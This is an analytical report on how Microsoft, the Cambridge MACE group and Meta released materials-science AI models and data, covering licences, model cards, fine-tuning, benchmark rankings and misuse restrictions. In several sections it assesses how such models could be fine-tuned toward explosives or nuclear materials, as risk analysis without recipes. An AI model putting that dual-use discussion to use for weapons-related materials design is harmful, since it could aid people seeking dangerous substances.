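Microsoft Research wrote in its announcement, *MatterGen* (2025), that it made the model public because this was the best way to have an impact on materials design.

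| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Code for training, generation, fine-tuning and evaluation | Released under MIT |
| Weights for two base models and seven fine-tuned models | Released under MIT |
| Training and fine-tuning data | Released; the source databases use CC BY 4.0 |
| Reference set of 845,997 crystals with DFT energies | Released |
| About 122,000 further reference structures from the ICSD | Withheld because of the ICSD's licence |
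| The exact weights behind the paper's results | Not in the release |

Microsoft retrained every public model with the public code, so the weights differ from those in the paper, and the README says results may differ slightly. The 38.57% on the model card therefore applies to the paper's weights, not the ones users download. The public evaluation program also uses an interatomic potential instead of DFT by default, and it lacks the ICSD structures. Outsiders cannot reproduce the headline test exactly, but they can come close, which is far more than anyone can do with GNoME.

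Publishing the data made the weights less important for controlling access to the model. Microsoft Research's *MatterGen* model card gives a time of about six minutes for one pass through the training data on eight Nvidia A100 chips, and the preprint reports 1.74 million training steps. These figures imply roughly six days of training. If Microsoft had published the data and code but kept the weights, a university group with eight such chips could have trained replacements within about a week. GNoME's potential cannot be retrained this way because DeepMind did not release its training data.

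Other groups took up the dataset quickly. *Materium* (2025), *CrystalREPA* (2026) and *Composable Crystals* (2026) all describe newer generators that use Alex-MP-20.

Researchers have used MatterGen mainly as the first stage of a longer search. Yeo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion–Model–Driven Discovery of Ferroelectrics for Photocurrent Applications*, generated 12,800 crystals in search of ferroelectrics, materials whose electric polarisation a voltage can reverse. A symmetry check left 2,392. Keeping only those with plausible chemical charges and energies on or below the hull left 44, a band gap filter left 11, and further calculations left two, Ca3P2 and LiCdP. The evidence for both is computational. *AI-driven Inverse Design of Complex Oxide Thin Films for Semiconductor Devices* (2026) describes a narrower use. Researchers used one of the released fine-tuned models to look for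 hafnium-zirconium oxides near 0.1 eV/atom above the hull, because the electrically useful form of hafnium oxide is not its most stable one.

### The model card and the missing elements

The model card lists three kinds of material as out of scope: crystals with more than 20 atoms in the unit cell, organic or non-crystalline materials, and crystals containing noble gases, radioactive elements or elements with an atomic number above 84. Microsoft removed the noble gases, technetium, promethium and all elements above 84 from the training data. The elements above 84 include thorium, uranium and plutonium, so the exclusions may look like a safeguard against nuclear uses.

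Microsoft does not describe them that way. The card gives no reason and refers readers to section C.1 of the paper's supplement. That section explains several other exclusions, such as the chemical systems set aside for testing, but neither it nor the same section of the preprint mentions the missing elements. A practical motive seems more likely than a concern about hazard. Noble gases are harmless and form few compounds. Hardly anyone could use a new promethium compound, which was one of Cheetham and Seshadri's complaints about GNoME's list.

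The exclusion is also inconsistent. In *Alex_MP-20_train*, a public listing of the dataset, Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues exclude elements with atomic number 84 and higher, while the card excludes those above 84, a difference that affects only polonium. There is a larger inconsistency in the second base model, which Microsoft trained on the smaller MP-20 dataset. *CrystalREPA* lists 89 elements in MP-20, but the card's exclusions would leave no more than 77. Unless Microsoft filtered its copy separately, that model's training data included at least 12 of the excluded elements. If Microsoft had removed these elements for safety, it would probably have checked both models.

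Hugging Face's template for model cards describes the out-of-scope section as a place for misuse and malicious use, as well as for tasks that a model does badly. In MatterGen's card, Microsoft used the section only for tasks that the model does badly. The card's "Bias, Risks, and Limitations" section covers the 20-atom limit and the 0.1 eV/atom threshold. The README has a link under a heading for responsible-AI documentation, and the MatterGen entry in Microsoft's model catalogue directs users to further advice on responsible use. None of the README, the catalogue entry itself or the discussion section of the *Nature* paper addresses misuse.

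MatterGen's MIT licence forbids no particular uses, so defence laboratories are as free to use the model as battery companies. Microsoft's announcement quotes a scientist at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, a large American defence research centre, on the laboratory's interest in MatterGen for "mission-enabling materials".

### Why fine-tuning matters more than the base model

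The base model is trained only to generate crystals that resemble its training data, which are mostly unremarkable stable solids. A user who wants a hazardous material would have to generate many crystals and test each one. Fine-tuning lets the user train the model to target chosen properties, and Microsoft does not control which ones.

According to the README, to train the model on a new property, a user adds a column of values to the dataset, registers the property's name, reprocesses the data, copies a settings file and starts the training. The software treats the column as plain numbers, so it works the same way for magnetism as for a property with military uses. The model card recommends at least several thousand labelled structures. A user with fewer may be able to fill in missing labels with a predictor, as the team did for the bulk modulus test.

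For explosives, however, the model's limits are a serious obstacle. Most military explosives are organic molecular crystals, which are out of scope. Their unit cells are also too big. A single molecule of TNT has 21 atoms, one more than MatterGen allows in an entire unit cell, and a real crystal has several molecules per cell. The training data also stop at 0.1 eV/atom above the hull, while energetic materials tend to lie much higher. Yeo and colleagues point out that the model may rarely or never produce large cells, less stable phases or unusual bonding. Fine-tuning on a new property does little to fix this, because the labelled crystals must still be of a kind the model can represent.

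The exclusion of organic crystals is only advice to users, and one of the 27 chemical systems in the team's benchmark combined carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen, oxygen and sulphur. A few simple inorganic energetic compounds would also fit within the 20-atom limit. Someone could use the public code to train a new model on different crystals, but they would need a suitable dataset, and Microsoft's weights would contribute little. Researchers who design explosives generally use models built for molecules instead.

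MatterGen also generates only a crystal's structure, with no synthesis route, and the team's own chemists made only one of the four crystals they attempted. The marginal risk for explosives therefore looks small. The risk from other hazardous properties of small inorganic crystals is harder to judge, because Microsoft has not published an assessment of any of them.

### MatterSim, the companion potential

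MatterGen's developers used MatterSim, a universal interatomic potential also from Microsoft, to relax the generated crystals and discard unstable ones before running DFT. AMD's guide to running the two models on its chips lists both as MIT-licensed. The README lists two public versions of MatterSim, and MatterGen's evaluation program runs the smaller one by default.

MatterSim's developers aimed for broader coverage than earlier potentials had. *MatterSim* (2024) reports that oxygen appears about eight times as often as most elements in MPtrj, the relaxation data from the Materials Project, and that many pairs involving elements heavier than lanthanum are rare or absent. The team generated its own training data to fill such gaps. According to The Decoder, the model covers temperatures from absolute zero to 5,000 kelvin and pressures up to 10 million atmospheres.

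Those conditions include the temperatures and pressures of a detonation, and a potential has no 20-atom limit. MatterSim is therefore closer to explosives research than MatterGen is, though it has attracted much less attention. However, a wide range of temperatures and pressures is not enough for the model to describe an explosive's chemistry correctly, because its training data must also include molecules breaking apart and reacting.

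## MACE-MP-0 and the academic universal potentials

MACE-MP-0 is a universal interatomic potential from a large academic collaboration led by Gábor Csányi's group at the University of Cambridge. The collaboration posted its preprint in December 2023, a month after DeepMind announced GNoME. Batatia, Benner and colleagues published the journal version, *A foundation model for atomistic materials chemistry*, in November 2025. The model's weights have an MIT licence and its training data are public. Several other MACE models have stricter licences, apparently for commercial reasons.

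### From atom positions to energy and forces

MACE-MP-0 is a message-passing network. Each atom starts with a list of numbers that depends only on its element. The program then updates the list using the distances and directions to every neighbour within 6 ångströms (Å), and this update is called the "message". In MACE, a message depends on the joint arrangement of up to four atoms, so it captures angles as well as distances, and two rounds of messages are enough. By the second round, the neighbours' lists already contain information about their own neighbours, so each atom's list reflects its surroundings out to 12 Å.

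A final step turns each list into a single number, the atom's share of the energy, and the program adds up the shares of all N atoms:

E = ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_N

Rotating a crystal should not change its energy. MACE ensures this by making the directional numbers in each list rotate with the crystal, a property called equivariance.

The force on an atom is the slope of the total energy with respect to that atom's position, with the sign reversed:

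F_i = −∂E/∂r_i

Suppose that moving one atom 0.01 Å to the right raises the total energy by 0.002 eV. The slope is 0.2 eV/Å, so the force on the atom is 0.2 eV/Å to the left, towards lower energy. The program finds the slopes for all the atoms at once by working backwards through the network's arithmetic, the same technique used to train neural networks, so it does not have to move each atom in turn.

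To simulate motion, the program converts the forces into accelerations, moves the atoms forward by a very short time step and repeats. The sample code on the MACE developers' documentation page, *Foundation models*, uses steps of half a femtosecond, so simulating a nanosecond takes two million steps. On one Nvidia A100 chip, MACE-MP-0 can simulate several nanoseconds of motion a day for 1,000 atoms, which is well beyond the usual limits of DFT simulations.

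Some potentials predict forces through a separate output instead of computing them from the derivative of the energy. This reduces the compute needed for training, but the predicted forces may not correspond to any energy function, and a simulated material can then gain or lose energy for no physical reason.

### One model for 89 elements

Researchers used to build a new machine-learned potential for almost every material they studied. Batatia and colleagues instead trained one network on MPtrj, which contains about 1.6 million relaxation frames from the Materials Project and covers 89 elements.

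Because each frame includes forces, counting the frames greatly understates how much information they contain. A frame with 30 atoms supplies one energy but 90 force components, three per atom. The team trained the network on energies, forces and stresses, weighting the forces and stresses ten times as heavily as the energies.

Training the medium-sized model took about 2,600 GPU hours and no new DFT calculations. The team writes that it could not have done the work without the trajectories that the Materials Project provided for free. Other groups could run and adapt the trained potential, which they could not do with GNoME's because it was unpublished.

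MACE-MP-0 is called "universal", but it was trained mainly on small inorganic crystals, 90% of which have fewer than 70 atoms in the repeating cell. It still produced stable simulations of liquids, burning hydrogen, a complete battery cell and a small protein, meaning that the atoms kept chemically sensible arrangements over long runs.

This may be partly because the crystals contain many local arrangements that also occur elsewhere. Batatia and colleagues compared the surroundings of atoms during a reaction on an indium oxide surface with those in the training data, and found similar ones in crystals where atoms had fewer neighbours than usual and in compounds that combine metals with organic molecules.

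### Tests and known failures

One of the larger tests used 13,912 metal-organic frameworks, porous crystals in which organic molecules link metal atoms. None came from the training data. The average energy error was 0.040 eV/atom, on energies that span nearly 4 eV/atom. That accuracy is impressive for unfamiliar materials but too low for many decisions about stability. In the example of elements A and B, an unstable crystal lay only 0.05 eV/atom above the hull.

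The model did better on some physical details. When the team simulated carbon dioxide sticking to a magnesium framework, the average distance between the magnesium and the gas molecule was 2.27 Å, the same as in experiments, and the angle was 137 degrees, compared with 131 in experiments. In another test, a salt crystal in water lost ions steadily and then crumbled, much as it did in simulations with a potential built for salt.

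The weaknesses mostly come from the training data:

- **Weak forces between molecules.** PBE, the functional behind the data, omits long-range attraction between molecules. Users can add a separate correction, but the model still gives inaccurate densities for liquids such as mixtures of ethanol and water.
- **High pressure.** The training set has almost no strongly compressed structures, which limits accuracy at high pressure.
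- **Metals next to their oxides.** The Materials Project applies an energy correction to eight transition metals only when oxygen or fluorine is also present. Energies for a metal and its oxide are therefore on different scales, and the team expects poor results where the two meet.
- **Magnetism and distant charges.** The model ignores magnetic states, and atoms more than 12 Å apart cannot affect each other's share of the energy.

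The first two are especially relevant to explosives, which are mostly molecular crystals and detonate at very high pressure. A simulation can also run stably and still give inaccurate physical properties, as *A Study on the Fine-Tuning Performance of Universal Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials (U-MLIPs)* (2025) warns.

The developers have revised the model several times. According to *Fine-Tuning Universal Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2025), a tutorial on adapting these models, MACE-MP-0b improved how the model handles repulsion between atoms that are very close together, 0b2 was more stable under high pressure, and 0b3 corrected errors in crystal vibrations. The journal paper's results come mostly from 0b3. In project notes from March 2025, preserved by the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms, the developers recommend the revised versions for fine-tuning but do not promise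 that they are better in every case.

### How little data fine-tuning needs

To fine-tune MACE-MP-0 for a new substance, Batatia and colleagues typically ran a simulation with the model, took about 100 snapshots, recalculated them with DFT and trained on the results. Training on so few examples can erase what a network learned earlier, so they mixed in a sample of the original training data. Force errors fell substantially in every application they tried. Models trained from scratch on the same snapshots were significantly worse in almost every case.

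Their most striking example needed only five DFT calculations per reaction. They studied the oxidation of carbon monoxide on copper and a step in converting carbon dioxide to methanol on indium oxide, following the energy along each path from starting materials to products. The original model put the energy barriers in roughly the right places but did not match DFT closely. After fine-tuning on five points from each path, it agreed very well with DFT except at the end of the carbon monoxide reaction, where it slightly overestimated the energy.

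The five points came from the same paths the team used for the comparison, so the result is good evidence that a few calculations can correct a known reaction, but weaker evidence about reactions nobody has calculated yet.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *Compact SO(3) Equivariant Atomistic Foundation Models via Structural Pruning*. They removed the least important parts of a MACE model, briefly retrained the rest and fine-tuned it on eight datasets, including water, copper and tungsten. Average energy errors were 70.1% lower than for models trained from scratch, and force errors were 34.4% lower. The pruned MACE models have up to four times fewer parameters than the originals, and one of them beat the MACE developers' small model on seven of nine leaderboard measures. Outsiders could do this work without the developers' help because they had the weights.

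The same procedure works in principle for an explosive, and researchers have built EMFF-MACE, a MACE potential for energetic materials. Released weights reduce the number of DFT calculations such a project needs, but it still requires DFT software, computing time and enough chemical knowledge to choose the right snapshots. It would probably also need far more than five calculations, because the original model is weak on molecular crystals and at high pressures.

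### Matbench Discovery and the newer models

As of late November 2026, MACE-MP-0 ranked 41st of 49 models on the Matbench Discovery leaderboard, which Riebesell and colleagues maintain. DFT confirmed 58% of the crystals it labelled stable, compared with 93% for the top-ranked model.

More data and better designs have contributed about equally to this progress. MACE-MPA-0 was trained on MPtrj and sAlex, a sample of the open Alexandria database. It has about eight times as many training frames as MACE-MP-0 and twice as many parameters. DFT calculations confirmed 85% of the materials it labeled stable. DPA-4.0.1-Pro, a larger model with a newer design, reached 86% with MPtrj as its only training data.

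The leaderboard's overall ranking uses a combined performance score (CPS). Half of the score measures how well a model identifies stable crystals, 40% how well it predicts heat conduction, and 10% how closely its relaxed structures match DFT. The heat test is sensitive to whether forces are smooth and consistent with the energy. Meta's eqV2 M, which was the best at finding stable crystals in October 2024, predicts forces directly, and its error on the heat test is 1.77, compared with 0.68 for MACE-MP-0. This is why eqV2 M is now 42nd, one place below MACE-MP-0.

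Researchers divide the entries into "compliant" and "non-compliant" models. As *Training a Foundation Model for Materials on a Budget* (2025) explains, compliant models train only on MPtrj or parts of it. This restriction reduces the risk that test crystals have leaked into the training data and makes comparisons between designs fairer. Non-compliant models may train on any data, and in practice they usually add other open datasets. *EquiformerV3* (2026) describes a common recipe of training on Meta's OMat24 and then fine-tuning on MPtrj and sAlex.

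The table compares MACE with four other potentials. The scores come from the leaderboard. The training times, in days on a single A100 chip, come from *DPA4* (2026), a paper by a mostly Beijing-based team.

| Potential | Parameters | CPS, compliant version | CPS, version with other data | Training time, compliant version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACE (MP-0 and MPA-0) | 4.7 and 9.1 million | 0.637 | 0.795 | 108 days |
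| NequIP-L | 9.6 million | 0.730 | 0.870 | 41 days |
| MatRIS-10M | 10.4 million | 0.778 | 0.877 | 224 days |
| EquiformerV3 | 30.3 million | 0.830 | 0.902 | 157 days |
| MatterSim v1 5M | 4.6 million | None | 0.767 | Not listed |

Extra data improved every design that has both versions, by 0.07 to 0.16. *Automatically Building and Updating a Knowledge Graph of MLIP Models* (2026) finds a similar pattern across many more models. It attributes the gain to combining several datasets and cautions against concluding that OMat24 and sAlex are simply better than MPtrj.

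PET-OAM-XL, from the Swiss university EPFL, took first place early in 2026 after Meta's models had long dominated, according to EPFL's *A New Reference Model for Machine-Learning–Driven Materials Discovery* (2026). By November it was eighth. The leaders were then DPA-4.1-Max-OAM-PFT at 0.913, Prophet-OAME-MBD at 0.912 and DPA-4.1-Max-OAM at 0.910, all non-compliant. The best compliant model, DPA-4.0.1-Pro, scored 0.840.

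Headlines do not always distinguish compliant from non-compliant models. DeepModeling's *DPA4 Tops Matbench Discovery* (2026) announced in May that DPA4 ranked first worldwide. That seems to have been true only among compliant models, since a non-compliant EquiformerV3 had scored 0.902 in April.

The benchmark favours open models in several ways. An earlier version of Matbench Discovery's submission rules required developers to publish their predictions for about 250,000 test crystals, the script that produced them and a list of training data. Small teams also have a fair chance in the compliant group, because everyone can download the same dataset. Closed models are at a disadvantage when the organisers add tests, because outsiders cannot run the models. GNoME's potential has a score for finding stable crystals but none for heat conduction or relaxed structures, although DeepMind could presumably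 run those tests. It therefore has no combined score and is listed last.

However, the earlier rules did not require developers to publish weights, and the ranking does not list licences, so a company has to look up each model's terms separately. MACE-MPA-0, in 25th place, and MatterSim, in 28th, both have MIT licences.

Public training data also mean that replacing a model takes little compute. The smallest DPA4 model that its developers tested on Matbench Discovery took the equivalent of 5.8 days to train on one A100 chip and scored 0.733, well above MACE-MP-0. Even if the Cambridge group could recall every copy of MACE-MP-0, a team with the DPA4 code, one such chip and the public dataset could train a better potential in under a week. The MACE-MP-0 weights therefore add very little risk now, whatever they added in 2023.

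Older models can remain in use for years. OpenKIM (2026), a repository that makes potentials work with many simulation programs, added the original medium-sized MACE-MP-0 in January 2026 and called it "venerable".

### The MACE licences

The developers' documentation lists a licence for each model:

| Model | Training data | Intended use | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACE-MP-0 | MPtrj | Inorganic materials | MIT |
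| MACE-MPA-0 | MPtrj and sAlex | Inorganic materials | MIT |
| MACE-OMAT-0 | OMat24 | Inorganic materials | Academic |
| MACE-MATPES-0 | MatPES, a newer set of DFT results | Inorganic materials | Academic |
| MACE-OFF23 | SPICE, a set of organic molecules | Organic molecules made of ten elements | Academic |
| MACE-MH-1 | OMat24, MatPES and sets covering molecules and surfaces | Materials, molecules and surfaces | Academic |

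"Academic" here means the Academic Software License. ACEsuit's *MACE-OFF models*, the repository for the organic models, summarises the terms as free for academic but not commercial use. Other groups use the same licence. The version in Allolio Group's *Usage and Licenses* (2025) lets people use, modify and share software for research, education and other non-commercial purposes, and reserves commercial rights for the copyright holders.

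Newer models do not always have stricter terms. MACE-OFF23, which has the stricter terms, dates from 2023, as does MACE-MP-0, while MACE-MPA-0 came out a year later under the MIT license. The software now loads MACE-MPA-0 by default, so a company that accepts the default gets a model it is allowed to use.

By contrast, the developers may have relaxed the code's licence at some point. Batatia and colleagues list it as MIT, but a surviving copy of MACE's repository carries the academic licence.

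The documentation doesn't explain why some models are restricted and others are not, but the developers' business interests suggest a commercial reason. Csányi and three co-authors of the 2025 paper are partners in Symmetric Group LLP, which licenses interatomic potentials commercially. *Accurate Crystal Structure Prediction of New 2D Hybrid Organic Inorganic Perovskites* (2024) discloses that the firm markets some MACE models. An academic licence suits that business because it lets universities use the models for free but requires companies to negotiate.

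The licence terms would be hard to reconcile with a safety motive. MACE-OFF23 covers carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen and oxygen, the main elements in military explosives, yet the terms allow any university explosives group to use it and exclude battery companies. A government weapons laboratory could argue that its work is non-commercial, at least under the Allolio Group's wording.

Military research bodies also supported the original project. One author of the 2025 paper worked at the US Naval Research Laboratory, and three others acknowledge partial funding from the US Air Force Research Laboratory. The paper's discussion of limitations covers accuracy and missing physics but not misuse.

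The academic licence probably restrains established companies, which have reputations to protect and lawyers. But it gives the developers limited commercial leverage, because the MACE code is under the MIT licence and much of the training data is public. A company willing to pay for the computing time can train its own equivalent of MACE-OMAT-0 on OMat24.

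## Meta's OMat24 dataset and UMA models

In October 2024, Meta's research division FAIR published OMat24, a dataset of 118 million DFT calculations on inorganic crystals. In May 2025, Meta released UMA (Universal Models for Atoms), a family of interatomic potentials trained on OMat24 and four other datasets. Anyone may use the OMat24 data if they credit the source. Access to UMA's trained weights is gated, and their licence allows commercial use but forbids military work, nuclear work and weapon development. GNoME, MatterGen and the MACE models have no comparable list of forbidden uses.

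### Crystals away from equilibrium

Potentials trained on relaxation frames tend to underestimate energies and forces when atoms are far from their resting positions, a fault called softening. Barroso-Luque, Shuaibi and colleagues (2024), in *Open Materials 2024 (OMat24) Inorganic Materials Dataset and Models*, attribute this to the training data. The frames in the MPtrj dataset show crystals settling into a low-energy arrangement, so most of them are close to an energy minimum, and a model trained on them underestimates how steeply the energy rises away from it.

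One way to measure softening is to plot a model's forces against DFT's and take the slope of the best-fitting line. A slope of 0.8 means the model typically gives 0.8 eV/Å where DFT gives 1.0. In a simulation, the forces pulling atoms back to their equilibrium positions would be too weak, so the atoms would vibrate too slowly.

Meta's team therefore deliberately disturbed crystals and ran DFT on the results. It started from relaxed structures in the Alexandria database, which has about 4.5 million materials, and used three methods to disturb them. The shares below are calculated from the subset sizes Meta lists for the 101 million training structures.

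| Method | What the team did | Share of training data |
|---|---|---|
| Short DFT simulations | Let the atoms move for 50 steps of 2 femtoseconds at 1,000 or 3,000 kelvin | 55% |
| Rattling | Shifted atoms at random, typically by about 0.5 Å, and deformed the cell | 36% |
| Rattling and relaxing | Shifted atoms by less, then recorded every step as the crystal relaxed again | 9% |

Rattling alone can push atoms into absurd positions. To avoid wasting DFT time on these, the team made 500 rattled candidates per crystal, estimated their energies with an earlier potential and kept five. The selection roughly followed a Boltzmann distribution, in which a structure's weight depends on its energy E and a temperature T:

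weight ∝ exp(−E / kT)

Here k is Boltzmann's constant. Under the exact formula, a candidate with 0.1 eV more energy than another gets about 2% of the other's weight at 300 kelvin and 31% at 1,000 kelvin. The team sampled at 300, 500 and 1,000 kelvin, so the dataset has both mildly and strongly distorted crystals.

Potentials trained only on OMat24 showed little or no softening, whatever their architecture. But Barroso-Luque and colleagues found that the usual fine-tuning on MPtrj and sAlex, which adapts models to Matbench Discovery's slightly different DFT settings, brings back some of the softening. A potential tuned for the leaderboard may therefore be slightly worse at simulating hot or strained materials.

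Scores on Matbench Discovery also rose, with Meta's eSEN-30M-OAM reaching an F1 of 0.925 and an average error of 18 meV/atom. Distorted structures seem to help even when they come from another field. Meta trained a small EquiformerV2 model first on OC20, a dataset of molecules on catalyst surfaces, and then on MPtrj. That model scored 0.837, compared with 0.890 when OMat24 replaced OC20.

OMat24 has gaps that matter for explosives. It covers only solid crystals without defects or surfaces, and Barroso-Luque and colleagues note that it does not deliberately include bond breaking or the high-energy states atoms pass through during a reaction.

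OMat24 includes calculations on nuclear materials. One rattled subset of 11.4 million structures contains thorium, uranium, neptunium and plutonium, according to ColabFit, a repository of training data for potentials. Microsoft removed all four elements from MatterGen's training data. OMat24 is not necessarily accurate for reactor or weapons materials, because PBE often poorly describes the electrons that dominate plutonium's chemistry. Meta published these calculations with no restriction on use, but then banned nuclear applications of the models it trained on them.

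### One potential for several kinds of chemistry

Chemists who study molecules and those who study crystals use different DFT settings, so the same atoms can have different computed energies in two datasets. Most earlier potentials therefore kept to one field. *UMA* (Wood, Dzamba and colleagues, 2025) combined five datasets with nearly 500 million structures in total: OMat24, OC20, a set of molecular crystals, a set of metal-organic frameworks that capture carbon dioxide, and OMol25.

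OMol25 covers molecules, including biomolecules, metal complexes and battery electrolytes. Meta reports that generating the dataset took 6 billion core hours, which is almost seven years on a machine with 100,000 processor cores. According to The Decoder's *Meta introduces OMol25 and UMA, new open AI tools for molecular research*, the data also include chemical reactions, which OMat24 lacks.

UMA passes messages between atoms up to 6 Å apart, as MACE does. The user specifies the total charge, the spin (which depends on unpaired electrons) and the dataset whose DFT settings the predictions should match.

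A model that covers so much chemistry needs many parameters, which would normally make it slow. Wood and colleagues reduced the cost with a "mixture of linear experts". In the small model, 32 sets of weights, the experts, share each linear operation, and the program blends their outputs:

y = α₁W₁x + α₂W₂x + … + α₃₂W₃₂x

The blending factors α depend only on the elements present, the charge, the spin and the chosen dataset. None of these changes while the atoms move, so the program can blend the weights once, before the simulation starts:

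W* = α₁W₁ + α₂W₂ + … + α₃₂W₃₂, and then y = W*x

If two experts have weights of 2 and 4, and their factors are 0.7 and 0.3, the blended weight is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.6. Every later step uses 2.6 instead of the two separate weights. The medium model, UMA-M, has 1.4 billion parameters but runs with about 50 million.

To save computing time, the team first trained the small and medium models to predict forces directly. It then removed the direct force output and fine-tuned the models to derive forces from the energy. This avoids the inconsistent forces that lowered the Matbench Discovery ranking of Meta's earlier eqV2 M model.

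| Model | Total and active parameters | Steps per second, 1,000 atoms | Matbench Discovery F1 | Energy error on unfamiliar molecules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMA-S-1.1 | 150 million, 6 million | 16 | 0.913 | 73.6 meV |
| UMA-S-1.2 | 290 million, 6 million | 24 | 0.921 | 44.2 meV |
| UMA-M-1.1 | 1.4 billion, 50 million | 3 | 0.929 | 59.9 meV |

Wood and colleagues measured the speeds on one Nvidia H100 chip, and part of the newer model's advantage comes from faster software. They suggest that predictions for molecules become practically useful at an error of about 43 meV, which UMA-S-1.2 nearly reaches. The F1 scores come from copies the team fine-tuned on MPtrj and sAlex. Meta's model card lists only the general versions, so a user who wants the same accuracy on the benchmark has to repeat the fine-tuning.

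UMA also did well outside inorganic crystals. In a test of finding the best position for a molecule on a catalyst, UMA-M-1.1 succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 61% for the best earlier model. When predicting the energy that holds a molecular crystal together, the three UMA versions had average errors of 2.1 to 3.2 kilojoules per mole, compared with 6.2 for a model that Meta trained only on molecular crystals.

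The molecular crystal result is the most relevant to explosives, and MACE-MP-0 is weak on molecular crystals. UMA's training data cover molecules, molecular crystals and some reactions, so it is a more natural starting point for fine-tuning on an explosive. It may still be inaccurate at detonation pressures. In the small and medium models, molecules more than 6 Å apart also have no effect on each other.

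Meta has continued to update the UMA models, and it archived the first small model because of a bug in how energy scaled with system size. FAIRChem's *UMA changelog* describes version 1.2, which added data on polymers, oxide catalysts and electrolyte-solid boundaries, for a total of about 520 million calculations. As of August 2026, the newest version on the model card was UMA-S-1.2.1. The medium model was still at 1.1, and the card did not offer UMA-L, a large model built to study scaling.

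### Open data and gated weights

Meta put different terms on different layers of the release:

| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| OMat24 data | CC BY 4.0 |
| OMol25 data and its polymer extension, OPoly26 | CC BY 4.0 |
| FAIRChem code for training and running the models | MIT |
| Weights of models trained on OMat24 alone or with MPtrj and sAlex | OMat24 License, gated download |
| Weights of UMA and the OMol25 models | FAIR Chemistry License, gated download |

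Meta's OMat24 dataset card, the paper's May 2026 revision and the documentation from FAIRChem, Meta's chemistry software project, all list the data's license as CC BY 4.0.

Meta lists the OMol25 dataset on the same gated page as the models trained on it. A notice there excludes several countries from "OMol25" without distinguishing the data from the model weights. But the data's licence lets anyone who has a copy share it, so the page's access restrictions only control who can download the data there.

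This arrangement reverses the more familiar one, in which a developer releases weights and keeps the training data. Barroso-Luque and colleagues say they opened the data because closed projects, including GNoME, had reported progress that outsiders could not check or build on. Meta has not explained why the weights need tighter terms than the data.

### What the licence allows and forbids

Meta's *FAIR Chemistry License v1* (2025) lets users run, copy, modify and share UMA free of charge, including for commercial use, according to the model card. Users own the modifications they make. Anyone who shares the weights, or a model derived from them such as a fine-tuned UMA, must do so under the same license and include a copy of it. Researchers who publish results obtained with UMA must acknowledge the model.

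The forbidden uses are in an acceptable use policy that forms part of the licence. Its second heading covers activities that risk death or bodily harm, and the items under it include:

- "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage"
- anything subject to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the US controls on arms exports
- guns and illegal weapons, including weapon development
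- illegal drugs and controlled substances
- the operation of critical infrastructure

The policy does not name explosives. A group designing a new military explosive would clearly breach it, but a company improving a blasting agent for quarries might not, unless its work counted as an activity that risks bodily harm.

In other places, the policy seems to forbid more than Meta could have intended. "Nuclear industries" includes civil reactor fuel and waste storage. The item on controlled substances would rule out work on many ordinary painkillers, although Wood and colleagues name drug discovery as a purpose of UMA. A lawyer could argue that each item applies only where the activity endangers people, since the heading mentions that risk, but a cautious company would probably want a written answer from Meta before relying on that reading.

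Before downloading UMA, a user must give a full legal name, a date of birth and the full name of their organisation, with all corporate identifiers. Meta does not offer the model in China, Russia, Belarus or comprehensively sanctioned jurisdictions. The licence grants "worldwide" rights, but a notice outside its numbered terms lists the excluded countries. The licence requires users to obey trade control laws but has no clause that specifically prohibits giving a copy to someone in China.

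Meta's terms changed between the first materials models and UMA, mostly in who can get the weights:

| | October 2024 licence | May 2025 licence | September 2025 revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attached to | OMat24 models | UMA and OMol25 models | OC25 models |
| Identity check | Contact information | Legal name, date of birth, organisation | The same; form also records country and IP location |
| Excluded countries | None listed | China, Russia, Belarus, comprehensively sanctioned jurisdictions | The same |
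| Military, nuclear and weapons clauses | Present | Same wording | Same wording |

Meta's *OMat24 License* (2024) described its models as available "for research use", although their model card already allowed commercial use. Meta's *FAIR Chemistry License v1* (2025) drops that phrase. Its September revision, attached to the OC25 catalyst models, does not materially change the rules.

The OC25 form has fields for name, date of birth, country and affiliation, and a box to acknowledge the licences, but no field for intended use. Names, birth dates and corporate identifiers are useful for checking people against sanctions lists but of little use for telling whether someone is designing a weapon, so the form appears to serve trade compliance more than the use policy.

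### A policy written for language models

Meta originally wrote the forbidden uses for other kinds of models. Its *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy*, written for a language model, has the same four headings in the same order and nearly the same words under each. The clause on military, nuclear and ITAR-controlled uses is identical. That clause also appears in Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy*, its *Seamless Acceptable Use Policy* for translation models, and its policy for Chameleon, a model for text and images.

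Much of the chemistry policy makes little sense for a program that takes atom positions and returns energies and forces. It forbids using UMA for spam, defamation, fake reviews and sexual solicitation, and passing off the model's outputs as human-generated. Meta adapted the policy from Llama 3's, mainly by replacing "Llama 3" with "Materials" and adjusting the surrounding phrases. Llama users must disclose the known dangers of "your AI system", but Meta mistakenly changed this to "your Materials", although the licence defines the Materials as Meta's.

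A phrase missing from the chemistry licences is even better evidence that Meta reused an old text. Meta's *Use Policy* for Llama 3.2, a language model from September 2024, extends the military clause to activities covered by two US laws, one on biological weapons and one that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. The copy of the Llama 4 policy in ScanCode LicenseDB, a public catalogue of licences, has the same addition. The chemistry licences came out after Llama 3.2 but use the older clause, which mentions neither law.

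The omission probably has little legal effect, because the chemistry policy already bars illegal weapons, terrorism and military uses. But a list of hazards written specifically for an interatomic potential is unlikely to include fake reviews and leave out chemical weapons. The clauses show that Meta applies a standard policy to many of its models. They are weak evidence that Meta assessed what UMA could contribute to a weapon.

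In one sentence of the UMA paper, Wood and colleagues acknowledge possible misuse and write that they reduced the risk by training on datasets designed for beneficial applications. This is a weak safeguard because the purpose of a dataset does not limit what a potential can simulate. Drug molecules, for example, consist largely of the same elements as military explosives.

### Signs of enforcement

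Meta can enforce the terms at the download page or after the download. It refuses some requests at the download page, though not always intentionally. In *Can I ask why I was rejected*, kaijiz1997, a doctoral student at Texas A&M University, described being refused access. Meta's staff replied that the problem had nothing to do with the student and granted access.

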